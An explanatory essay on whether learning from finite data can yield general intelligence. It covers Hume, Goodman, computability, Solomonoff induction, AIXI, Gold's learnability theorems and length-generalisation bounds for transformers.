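# Whether learning from finite data can yield general intelligence, and how far learned models can extrapolate

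## What learning from finite data means, and why it is in question

Learning from data means using a limited number of observed cases to work out a rule for cases nobody has observed yet. People do this all the time, and so do the programs of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer derives its rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Such programs now write prose, generate images, play games and predict the structures of proteins, and each learned from a finite set of examples. Philosophers, mathematicians and engineers disagree about whether such a set could ever be enough for general intelligence, and about how far beyond it a learned rule stays correct. Current systems provide evidence for both sides. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) notes that the best models outperform people on some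 difficult tasks but fail badly on others that people find easy, so observers wonder how the models could do so well without understanding, or so badly if they have it.

### One sequence, many rules

Most people continue the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 32, because each number doubles the one before. If every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, and no three lines cross at the same spot, the lines divide the disc into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, but only 31 for six. In *Misleading Sequence*, Su recommends the example for showing students why mathematicians insist on proofs.

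The true count is not hard to derive. Start with the undivided disc, which is one region, and draw the lines one at a time. Each line adds one region, plus one more for every earlier line that it crosses. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. There are C(n, 2) lines, one per pair of points, and C(n, 4) crossings, since every set of four points produces exactly one. The total is

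C(n, 4) + C(n, 2) + 1,

which is also the formula in OEIS's *Maximal number of regions obtained by joining n points around a circle*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Five points give 5 + 10 + 1 = 16 and six give 15 + 15 + 1 = 31. The agreement with doubling has a reason. The count also equals the sum of the first five entries in a row of Pascal's triangle, a row that has n entries and adds up, as a whole, to a power of two. Up to five points the sum takes in the whole row. At six points it leaves out the last entry, a 1.

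Many other rules also fit the first five numbers. For any number k, we can add the term (k/120)(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) to the formula. This term is zero for n = 1 to 5 and equals k at n = 6, so the first five numbers stay the same and the sixth becomes 31 + k. A sixth observation would eliminate most of these rules, but adding a similar term with the extra factor (n−6) produces many new rules that agree on the first six numbers and differ at the seventh.

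A learner is a procedure that takes in observations and returns a rule for predicting or acting. The finite set of observations it learns from, here the five counts, is its training data. The rules it can return make up its hypothesis class. A learner restricted to "multiply by a constant" could find only the doubling rule, while one restricted to polynomials of degree at most four would find the circle formula, because only one such polynomial passes through the five points. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one rule over another when both fit the data, such as the restriction to polynomials or a preference for short formulas. A learner that only stores the five counts in a table has memorised them, and it gives no answer for six points.

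A distribution is the set of probabilities with which different cases turn up. The doubling rule for the circle is always right if n is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 5, but it is wrong half the time if n is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10. At ten points it gives 512, when the right answer is 256. New cases are "in distribution" if they turn up with the same probabilities as the training data, and "out of distribution" if they do not. How good a rule is depends on which cases it will be applied to, and the training data alone do not determine that.

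### Four meanings of extrapolation

Loosely, interpolation is predicting cases that lie between or close to the observed ones, and extrapolation is predicting cases outside them. "Outside" has at least four meanings. Suppose a learner sees drawings of circles with up to ten points on them and has to predict the number of regions.

| What the new case goes beyond | Training drawings | New case |
|---|---|---|
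| The range of observed values | All points lie on the upper half of the circle | Points on the lower half |
| The training distribution | Points lie at random positions all round the circle | Six evenly spaced points, where three lines meet in the centre and only 30 regions result |
| The size or length of the observed instances | At most ten points | A hundred points |
| The concepts present in the data | Circles and lines only | Four-dimensional space cut by hyperplanes, the flat three-dimensional slices that divide it |

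How hard these cases are depends on the learner's rule. A learner whose rule ignores rotation can handle the lower half of the circle. Even the correct formula fails for the evenly spaced points, because it holds only when no three lines meet at a single point inside the circle. Yet every position and every number of points falls within what the learner has seen. A learner with the formula can easily handle a hundred points, which a table of seen cases would not cover. According to the OEIS entry, the maximum number of regions is the same for n − 1 hyperplanes in four dimensions as for n points on the circle. A learner might therefore have the right numbers for the four-dimensional problem but no way to work out that they apply.

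People who disagree about extrapolation often mean different things by it. Freeborn gives the example of two standards for interpolation. In 2021 Balestriero and colleagues counted a prediction as interpolation only if the new input lay inside the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point with 784 coordinates, and in spaces of more than about a hundred dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the hull. By this standard nearly everything that image classifiers do is extrapolation. François Chollet had proposed another standard in 2019. Natural images fill only a thin, curved region, called a manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values, and a network may only interpolate along it. Freeborn thinks both accounts are probably right, and that networks are likely to be poor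 at going beyond the manifold. The claim about the hull is a matter of geometry, but the claim about the manifold is harder to test because one can rarely tell where the manifold ends except by seeing where the network begins to fail.

An experiment by Gary Marcus, which Freeborn also reports, shows that the same failure can count as one of interpolation or extrapolation, depending on the definition chosen. Marcus trained a small network on a few even numbers to return whatever number it received. It did well on nearby even numbers but produced nonsense for odd ones, which Marcus took as a failure to extrapolate. That is true only relative to the training distribution, in which odd numbers had zero probability. On the number line, the network failed to interpolate, since an odd number such as 7 lies between 6 and 8.

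### Hume and Goodman

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), Hume asked why the fact that bread has nourished us should lead us to expect that other bread that looks and feels the same will do so too. Logic alone gives no reason, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature changes. Arguments from experience, such as "it has always worked so far", already assume that the future will resemble the past, so using one to support that assumption is circular. Philosophers disagree about what this argument establishes. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, distinguishes two possible conclusions: that no chain of reasoning leads from past to future cases, and the stronger claim that we are not justified in making the step. Some commentators hold that Hume drew only the weaker one, and he did write that "none but a fool or madman"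 would dispute the authority of experience. His argument shows that a record of success, however long, does not prove success beyond the record. It does not show that predictions from experience fail, and it applies equally to people and machines. Some philosophers answer that an argument for a probable conclusion is enough, since certainty is too much to ask. The guarantees of learning theory are probabilistic in this way, and they depend on assumptions of their own.

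The philosopher Nelson Goodman found a further difficulty, which remains even if we trust the past as a guide to the future. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out, these observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but for an emerald first examined after t, the first rule predicts green and the second blue. We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. If we take "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green) as the basic terms, the definition of "green" mentions a date in the same way: a green thing is grue if examined before t and bleen if not. Goodman's own solution was to prefer "green" because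 it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. This describes how we choose but doesn't show that we choose well. The riddle shows only that neither the evidence nor the form of the words rules out blue emeralds, not that they are a reasonable bet.

An appeal to simplicity runs into the same problem, because what counts as simple depends on the language. *Limitations*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, describes eight situations using three yes-or-no variables, x, y and z, and then using three new variables, each the parity of some of the originals (true when an odd number of them are true). The parity of x, y and z takes a large decision tree to express in the original variables but is a single variable in the new ones. Conversely, y is a single original variable but the parity of all three new ones, so it takes a large tree to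 express in the new variables. The textbook's reply is that languages have evolved to be useful. This is a fair answer for everyday problems, but less reassuring for problems unlike those the language evolved to handle. Swoyer (2003) concludes that inference of any sort, from learning a first language to microphysics, requires some restriction on the hypotheses one is prepared to consider. In the terms above, a learner needs a hypothesis class and a bias, and the no-free-lunch theorems express this idea mathematically.

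### What no program can compute

Some rules are out of reach for a different reason. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, called a number computable if its decimal digits are "calculable by finite means", and remarked that one could treat functions in much the same way. His model was an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of instructions. According to a summary of the paper in *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, he argued that such machines can do anything a person could do by following a definite method. Here, a function is computable if some program always halts with the right answer.

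Not every well-defined function is computable. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose some program H always decided this correctly. One could then write a program G that takes the text of a program, uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite. When G is given its own text, it loops for ever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". H is wrong either way, so no such program exists. Textbooks usually credit Turing with this proof. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) lists many that do and examines whether they are right, since Turing's 1936 paper treats closely related problems, such as whether a machine ever prints a given symbol, and the name "halting problem" dates only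 from the 1950s.

Although no program can decide halting for all programs, many individual programs can be proved to halt, and software tools do this routinely for some kinds of code. The result assumes unlimited memory. A machine with finite memory must eventually stop or repeat an earlier state, so in principle one can always find out whether it halts, though this can be impractical because a memory of a million bits has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 states. For any finite list of programs, a correct table of answers also exists, and a program could contain that table. The result still limits learning, because the rule returned by a learner running on a computer is itself a program. However many solved examples of halting the learner receives, it cannot return a rule that is right for all the remaining programs.

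### Networks and language models

Most of the learners in dispute today are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Each layer of the calculation multiplies the numbers it receives by some parameters, adds others, and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones on the training data. Developers then check the trained network on test data, examples kept out of training.

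Freeborn explains that, with that bend, the whole network amounts to a surface made of flat pieces joined at their edges. He trained a small network, with two inner layers of 24 units each, on 262,144 points from a smooth landscape with a peak and a crater, and it produced a faceted copy of the landscape. In a literal sense, then, such networks are curve fitters, but this doesn't settle how far a curve continues to follow the truth beyond the fitted points, which is the question at issue.

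A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences of small units, which for text are usually words or parts of words. At each layer, the calculation for one unit draws on other units in the sequence, with weights that depend on what those units are. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next units of a text, and most current ones are transformers. Developers train them on very large collections of writing, and usually again on human judgements and on tasks with checkable answers. To produce text, the system picks a next unit using the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats.

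### What general intelligence would require

General intelligence here means the ability to reach goals across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Other writers use narrower or more demanding definitions. This working definition makes general intelligence a matter of degree and leaves aside consciousness and likeness to human beings. It doesn't require success at all tasks, because no program can do some of them, such as solving the halting problem. A system that did well only in distribution would not meet the definition, however large its training data. A task may be unfamiliar in any of the four ways in the table.

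Three questions follow. How far can learning from finite data reach, and under which assumptions about the learner and its world? What do the limits of computability and physics make impossible for any learner, however much data it has? Must a generally capable agent model everything in its world, or can it reach its goals with much less?

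## The ideal predictor of 1964 and why no computer can run it

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a learner that considers every program as a hypothesis and favors short ones. If a computable process produces the data, the learner's total error over an infinite sequence of predictions is finite. No computer can run this learner, and most later work concerns how much of the guarantee remains for learners that a computer can run.

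### Weighting every program

The task is to predict the next bit, 0 or 1, of a sequence from the bits so far. Computers store text, images and measurements as bits, so this covers more than it seems to. One first picks a reference machine, a universal computer on which every computable process has a program. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, define the method in a way that comes down to four steps:

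1. Give every program a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits.
2. Run all the programs and discard those whose output does not begin with the observed bits.
3. Take as the probability of a 1 the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs whose next bit is 1.
4. When the next bit arrives, discard the programs that got it wrong and go back to step 3.

If M(x) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x, the probability of a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x).

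Suppose only three programs remain, with lengths of 10, 12 and 13 bits, and the shortest continues with 0 while the others continue with 1. Their weights are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1, so 0 has a probability of 8/11, or about 73%. If the next bit is 1, this eliminates the shortest program, and the 12-bit program then has the largest weight. In reality, infinitely many programs fit any finite data. One reason for choosing these weights is that tossing a fair coin for each bit would produce any particular program of length ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ. Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than one. Rescaling corrects this, and the figures below use the rescaled probabilities.

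The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a low complexity, because a short loop prints them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of results. For a random source, K is the length of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities, so a fair coin has a low complexity even though a long sequence of its results almost certainly has a high one.

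No program can compute K for every string. If one could, we could use it to write a program that searches all strings and prints the first whose complexity exceeds some number n. This program would consist of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. For large enough n, the program would be shorter than n bits yet print a string that no program of n bits or fewer can print. A computer can approach K from above by running more and more programs and keeping the shortest that has printed the string so far, but it cannot tell when it has found the shortest of all.

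### A bound on the total error

Suppose a program of N bits generates the data, and we always predict whichever bit has more weight behind it. Every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The weights add up to at most one at the start, and the true program's weight of 2^−N is never eliminated, so there can be at most N errors, however long the sequence. If the program simulates a moving fluid, then after at most N errors we will predict every later bit of the simulation correctly.

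For random sources, the error at each step is the difference between the predicted and the true probability of a 1. Solomonoff proved a bound on the squares of these errors 14 years after he proposed the method, as Hutter (1999), in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, recounts. With μ for the true source and E for the average over the sequences it might produce, the bound is

Σ E[(M(1 | past) − μ(1 | past))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ),

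where the sum runs over all steps for ever. (Grau-Moya and colleagues count the squared errors for both 0 and 1, which doubles each side.)

The proof uses the fact that M gives every sequence at least 2^−K(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. If we penalise a predictor at each step by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, M's total penalty on any sequence therefore exceeds μ's by at most K(μ) bits. Sterkenburg (2026) derives this in *Solomonoff induction*. A standard inequality limits the squared error at each step to (ln 2)/2 times the expected excess penalty at that step, and adding up the steps gives the bound.

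For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347. The expected squared error can therefore exceed 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of ten percentage points, on at most about 34,700 steps. These steps can come late in the sequence. A source that changes its behaviour at step one billion is still a single computable source, whose program includes the time of the change, and many of the errors may come just after the change.

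The guarantee holds only if the source is computable, which Sterkenburg regards as an inductive assumption like any other. One could defend it by claiming that nature itself is computable, but he finds that claim hard to evaluate. The bound also applies only to prediction along the sequence the source actually produces. If the data include a person's actions and their results, it does not cover predictions about what would have followed an action the person never took.

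Partial patterns are harder to learn than complete ones. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that if every second bit of a sequence repeats the one before it, and the other bits follow no computable rule, the errors on the repeated bits tend to zero. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) shows that for some partial patterns the errors still add up to infinity. The sum of the squared errors stays finite, but the paper's bound on that sum grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern, whereas Solomonoff's bound for a complete pattern is proportional to that length.

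### A sequence against every computable predictor

A computer following the four steps would have to run infinitely many programs. Some never print another bit, and the halting problem prevents the computer from identifying all of those. An argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 also rules out any cleverer program that would achieve the same by other means. Putnam was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to develop a formal logic of induction. He required such a logic to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and proved that no method meets both requirements.

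Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence, one bit at a time, that defeats it. At each step, we compute the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and write down a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. For example, one simple predictor estimates the probability of a 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2). If we write 0 whenever there is a tie, the sequence that defeats it is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, a pattern that is easy to continue.

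On this sequence, the predictor's squared error is at least 0.25 at every step, so its total error grows without limit. The sequence is computable because the predictor is: a program can generate it by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction. Adding that program to the predictor doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged predictor has its own opposing sequence. Solomonoff's predictor avoids the problem only because no program can compute its probabilities, so no program can generate the sequence on which it would fail.

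A computer can approximate the ideal predictor by running more programs for longer, which can only raise its estimate of M(x) towards the true value. But a prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, and the ratio can rise or fall, so there is no way to know how close the current prediction is to the ideal one. Anyone who needs a prediction must stop the calculation at some point. If a computable rule decides when, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg adds that the argument also works against predictors with access to an oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem.

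The opposing sequence is built to defeat one particular predictor, and the argument gives no reason to think such sequences are common. The weather does not depend on the forecast, for example, but in markets and games people act on one another's predictions, and something closer to Putnam's construction can occur.

### How complex a powerful predictor must be

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) uses this construction to derive a lower bound on the size of predictors. It defines a predictor as learning a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors on it, a criterion that goes back to identification in the limit. The program that does the opposite of what a predictor predicts is only a fixed number of bits longer than the predictor, so every predictor fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than itself. A predictor that can learn all sequences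 of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least n, give or take a constant.

Predictors of roughly this size exist. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. No program can compute h for every n, but for any fixed n, h is a number of about n bits, which we could write into the predictor if we knew it. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed enough symbols, then predicts the next symbol from one of those that agrees with the data. Once it has seen enough data to tell the remaining sequences apart, it makes no more errors.

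Legg also showed that we cannot use mathematical proof to identify very powerful predictors. For any consistent formal system that can express such claims, there is a number m such that, for any n above m, the system cannot prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. A predictor could still be this powerful without anyone being able to prove it. The argument resembles the proof that K is uncomputable. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it concerns, but a predictor that powerful has no short program. Legg estimates that m would be on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine.

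These results are less discouraging in practice than they sound, because a simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 will eventually be right about a million random bits followed by endless 0s. Legg shows that one short, fixed program can learn every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute, from some point on. Only sequences too slow to compute in practice require a complex predictor. But the short program is useless, because after 100 bits of data it has to run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each. For sequences that computers could actually generate, the obstacle is therefore computing time rather than the size of the predictor.

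### The choice of reference machine

Complexity depends on the reference machine. Any universal machine can run programs written for any other using a translation program, so changing the machine changes every complexity by at most a constant c, the length of the translator. This is the invariance theorem. Switching to a worse machine therefore adds at most about 0.35c to the bound on total prediction error.

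The constant can be arbitrarily large. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that on a machine whose shortest useful program is longer than m bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than m errors, even on the simplest sequence. With finite data, the answer to Goodman's riddle therefore depends on the choice of machine. On an ordinary machine, "green until observation t, then blue" requires a longer program than "always green" because the program has to specify t. For a typical t of about a million, this takes some 20 extra bits and reduces the hypothesis's weight by a factor of about a million. On a machine with "grue" among its basic instructions, "always green" would require the longer program. Both machines would give good predictions in the long run, but they could disagree for a long time after t.

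Sterkenburg is not convinced that Solomonoff's method justifies Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable, although its supporters often say it does. The proof of the guarantee needs only that every computable source has some positive weight, and many other ways of assigning weights achieve this. Any scheme must give most of its infinitely many hypotheses small weights to keep the sum finite, but this does not determine which hypotheses get the largest weights.

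Solomonoff suggested that the ideal could serve as a "gold standard" that practical methods approximate more closely as computers improve. Sterkenburg objects that every computable predictor already counts as an approximation, given a suitable reference machine and suitable limits on running time. He concludes that the advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. Supporters usually answer worries about the reference machine by saying that all versions agree in the long run, and worries about computability by saying that approximations are good enough. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that they cannot combine these answers, because no computable approximation has the long-run behaviour on which the first answer relies. Anyone who prefers one approximation to another needs some other reason, and that reason will be an ordinary inductive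 bias.

### Training networks on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to train neural networks to approximate the ideal predictor. They generated random programs in a small language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the outputs, of up to 256 symbols each. In theory, a network trained to minimise its prediction penalty on unlimited data of this kind would reproduce a version of Solomonoff's predictor with limits on program length and running time, if the network could represent that version and training found it. The researchers call these assumptions unrealistic.

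Larger networks predicted the programs' outputs better than smaller ones. A separate experiment used a restricted family of random sources for which the best possible predictor is known. The largest transformer matched that predictor, and so did the largest LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. Transformers trained on random programs also did slightly better on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But the transformers failed to generalise to sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training, whereas the ideal predictor's guarantee holds for sequences of any length. Grau-Moya and colleagues accept that they cannot guarantee their networks anything like its universality.

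*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows how much error a small shortfall from the ideal can cause. If a network's expected penalty, over all sources weighted as in training, is 0.001 bits higher than the ideal predictor's, then its total squared error, averaged over the same sources, is at most 0.0007 higher. The error on a single rare source can be much larger. Suppose the network guesses at random for 1,000 steps after an opening that occurs once in a million sequences. This hardly affects the average, but on a source that always begins with that opening, the network makes all 1,000 bad predictions. Its total squared error on that source, counting both symbols, could be about 500, while the ideal predictor's would stay below about 14 if the source had a weight of one in a million.

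In general, this extra loss can grow in proportion to 2^K, where K is the complexity of the source, and Li and Teng prove that it grows this fast for infinitely many sources. Changing the reference machine also matters more, because a translator of c bits can raise the average loss from the shortfall by a factor of about 4^c, which is roughly a million for c = 10. More training data reduce the error due to a finite sample, but only for sequences of the same length as in training. Li and Teng leave longer sequences as an open problem. They say that AI tools drafted the proofs, which they then checked and revised.

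Researchers disagree about whether ordinary language models also approximate the ideal predictor. *Learning Universal Predictors* describes their ability to learn new tasks from a few examples as a possible sign of a rough approximation, and *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) claims outright that they are approximations. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects that claim, arguing that good compression shows only that a model exploits statistical regularities. The digits of pi illustrate the difference. A short program can print them, so the ideal predictor would soon get them right, but a compressor that looks for repeated strings would find almost nothing to exploit. On Sterkenburg's view, the dispute has no clear meaning until someone specifies a reference machine.

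### From prediction to action

Achieving goals requires choosing actions as well as predicting. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's predictor with planning in an ideal agent called AIXI. At each step, AIXI chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI gives each possible environment a weight based on the length of its program and discards those that contradict the history so far. It then calculates the expected total reward of every plan, including plans whose later actions depend on later observations. Distant rewards usually count for less in this total. AIXI takes the first action of the plan with the highest total.

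Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights in 2007 to define a measure of intelligence. Let V(π, ν) be the expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that a way of behaving π earns in an environment ν. The intelligence of π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(ν) · V(π, ν),

with the sum over all environments that the method admits. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts about a thousand times as much as one of 20. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. If the measure is right, general intelligence consists of ideal prediction plus planning, and anything else we associate with it, such as curiosity or the use of concepts, matters only so far as it contributes to these. The strength of the proposal is that it makes "a wide range of tasks" precise without a list of tasks chosen by people.

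A predictor with bad initial weights can correct itself, because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted. But an agent's data depend on its actions, so AIXI may never learn the results of actions it doesn't take. Leike and Hutter exploit this with what they call a dogmatic prior. For example, an agent might choose between a left and a right door at every step. One of its hypotheses is that everything is normal as long as it goes left, but that going right leads to zero reward forever. Going left never provides evidence against this hypothesis, so if it starts with 99% of the weight, it keeps 99%. The expected reward for going right then stays below 0.01, and AIXI keeps going left as long as it expects more than that from the left door, even if the right door is in fact much better. With a suitable choice of reference machine, the same construction works for any computable way of behaving.

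There is therefore no invariance theorem for AIXI. The intelligence measure has the same weakness. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on another, and that any computable behaviour scores close to the maximum on some machine. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, describes a machine for which a version of AIXI with limited computing time never acts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that these examples refute researchers' earlier conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment. Extra exploration helps. In Thompson sampling, for instance, the agent picks one hypothesis at random, according to the current weights, and acts for a while as if it were true. Such an agent would eventually go through the right-hand door, even if the punishment were real.

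Other critics object to the weights themselves. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. An essay in the journal Glass Bead argues that simplicity is a useful guide only within a particular theory, whose concepts give it meaning, and is arbitrary without one. The weights' dependence on the reference machine is a precise version of this problem. But this complaint doesn't refute the broader idea that intelligence is success across many environments, because that idea doesn't require these particular weights.

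AIXI also cannot consider a world that contains AIXI. Its hypotheses are limited to environments that a program can at least approximate from below, and its own behaviour is harder to compute than that. It also plans as if it will always take the actions its calculation selects, which would be false for a robot whose computer might be damaged or switched off. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviews several proposed repairs. One, called Self-AIXI, treats the agent's own behaviour as uncertain and predicts it along with the environment. Another, reflective AIXI, adds hypotheses that can consult an oracle, which answers questions about machines that use the same oracle and may answer at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Such an oracle can be approximated in the limit, so a computer could run a version of reflective AIXI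 that gives provisional answers at any time. Reflective AIXI itself is still an ideal with unlimited computing power, and it is unclear how it would treat the prospect of improving itself.

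## Whether finite examples can fix a rule, from 1967 to transformers

Solomonoff's predictor averages over all the programs that still fit the data, rather than choosing one. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied learners that must output a single rule, and asked when examples are enough to get that rule exactly right. Researchers now use his framework to study length generalisation, the ability to give correct answers on inputs longer than any in the training data.

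### Right without knowing it

Gold treated a language as a set of strings. The learner receives one piece of information at a time and guesses a rule after each one. It identifies the language in the limit if, after some finite time, its guesses are all the same and all correct. The information can come from an informant, which tells the learner whether each string belongs to the language, or from a text, which lists only strings that do. Both sources eventually present every relevant string. According to Gold's abstract, as reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, a learner can identify every language in a very broad class, the context-sensitive languages, from an informant. But no learner can identify even all the regular languages, those that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise, from a text.

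With an informant, a learner can find the right rule by going through a list of candidates and always guessing the first one that fits the data so far. Every wrong rule ahead of the right one gives the wrong answer for some string, and the learner drops it once that string appears. After finitely many changes, the learner reaches the right rule and stays there. As Chen, Ma and Li point out in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025), this works for any class of rules that a computer can list, including everything that transformers with finite precision can decide. It doesn't work for the class of all computable rules, because no computer can list programs for all of them without also listing some that never halt.

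A learner can find the correct rule without knowing that it has. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one candidate rule answers "no" to every case and each of the others answers "yes" to exactly one case. If the learner tries "always no" first and that rule is true, the learner is right from the start. But after any finite number of cases, all labelled "no", infinitely many other rules still fit.

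Learning from a text is harder because no string in the text can contradict a guess that is too large. Let L1 contain only the string a, let L2 contain a and aa, and so on, and let L∞ contain every string of a's. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a proof that applies to any such growing chain of languages together with their union. We show the learner a repeatedly until it guesses L1, then add aa until it guesses L2, and so on. If the learner never makes the next guess, we keep repeating the same strings, and it never identifies the language they make up. If it always makes the next guess, the strings it sees form a complete text for L∞, and it has changed its guess infinitely often. Either way, it fails on one of the languages. All of them are regular, so no learner can identify every regular language from a text.

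Many cognitive scientists took this theorem as evidence that children must have innate knowledge of grammar, and others attacked it for that reason. Johnson shows that both sides often misread it. Any single language is learnable, since a learner that always guesses English will be right about English. The difficulty comes from how the languages in a class relate to one another. The theorem also covers every learner, whatever its biases or memory, so a preference for smaller languages, for instance, cannot make the class learnable. Within Gold's model, the only remedy is a smaller hypothesis class. Another remedy is to change the model, which requires success on every possible text, including texts arranged to mislead the learner. If strings instead appear at random, and the learner knows how probable each string is under each language, then never seeing a long string is evidence against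 L∞.

### Knowing when to stop

Gold also defined a stricter kind of success, finite identification, in which the learner may see any number of examples before naming a rule, but the rule it names must be correct. This is possible only if, for every rule in the class, some finite set of labelled examples eliminates all the others. Even the class of all finite languages fails this condition, because the language might always contain another string longer than any checked so far.

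Finite examples can fix a rule if its size is limited, because there are only finitely many rules with descriptions of up to c bits, and a finite set of examples is enough to distinguish them. Chen and colleagues define the length complexity at size c as the smallest number N such that any two different rules of size up to c give different answers on some string of at most N symbols. They assume ideal training data, which contains every string up to a given length with its correct label. If that length is below N, at least two rules fit the same data, so no learner can guarantee picking the right one. At N or above, a learner that returns the simplest rule consistent with the data is always right.

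For example, one rule might accept strings of balanced brackets nested at most 4 deep, and another might accept those nested at most 5 deep. They disagree only on balanced strings whose maximum depth is exactly 5, and the shortest of these is ((((())))). The two rules therefore give the same answer on all 1,023 strings of fewer than 10 brackets (counting the empty string), and on all but one of the 1,024 strings of exactly 10. After training on every string of up to 9 brackets, a learner that considers both rules has no evidence about which is right, and a larger network or a longer training run on the same strings would not provide any.

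For some classes of rules, one can calculate a sufficient string length in advance. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of states. The rule for depth 4 needs six states, one for each depth from 0 to 4 and one for strings that have already broken the rule, and the rule for depth 5 needs seven. Chen and colleagues prove that strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough to distinguish all automata with at most c states. For seven states this gives 12 symbols, slightly more than these two rules require.

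Chen and colleagues also show that a computable upper bound on length complexity exists exactly when a program can decide whether any two descriptions in the class define the same rule. If we can compute a sufficient length, we can compare two descriptions by trying both on every string up to that length. If they never differ, they define the same rule. Conversely, if we can decide equivalence, we can list all pairs of descriptions up to size c, discard the equivalent pairs, and search for the shortest string that separates each remaining pair. The search always ends, and the length of the longest string found gives N.

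Some familiar classes, such as the context-free languages, fail the condition. A context-free grammar describes a language by rules for replacing symbols, and can express unlimited nesting. A learner with an informant will eventually settle on the right language. But no program can decide whether two context-free grammars describe the same language, so no computable function of the grammar's size gives a training length at which the learner could safely stop.

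### Transformers as counting programs

Researchers apply this theory to transformers by using a small programming language called C-RASP to describe what transformers can recognise. Its basic operation counts how many positions up to the current one meet some condition. Programs can add and subtract counts, compare the result with a constant, and combine conditions with "and" and "not". To recognise brackets nested at most 4 deep, a program checks that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets is between 0 and 4 at every position, and equals 0 at the end. This program has depth two because it counts positions where a condition about other counts holds.

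C-RASP programs recognise exactly the same languages as transformers that round their numbers to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention, the operation that lets one position use information from others. The correspondence preserves depth, so two-layer transformers match programs of depth two. Chen and colleagues found computable bounds for some restricted one-layer and two-layer programs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no computable bound exists for C-RASP in general, even at depth two. The two results are consistent because the restricted two-layer programs cannot use constant offsets, such as the 4 in the bracket rule, and so cannot recognise brackets with a depth limit.

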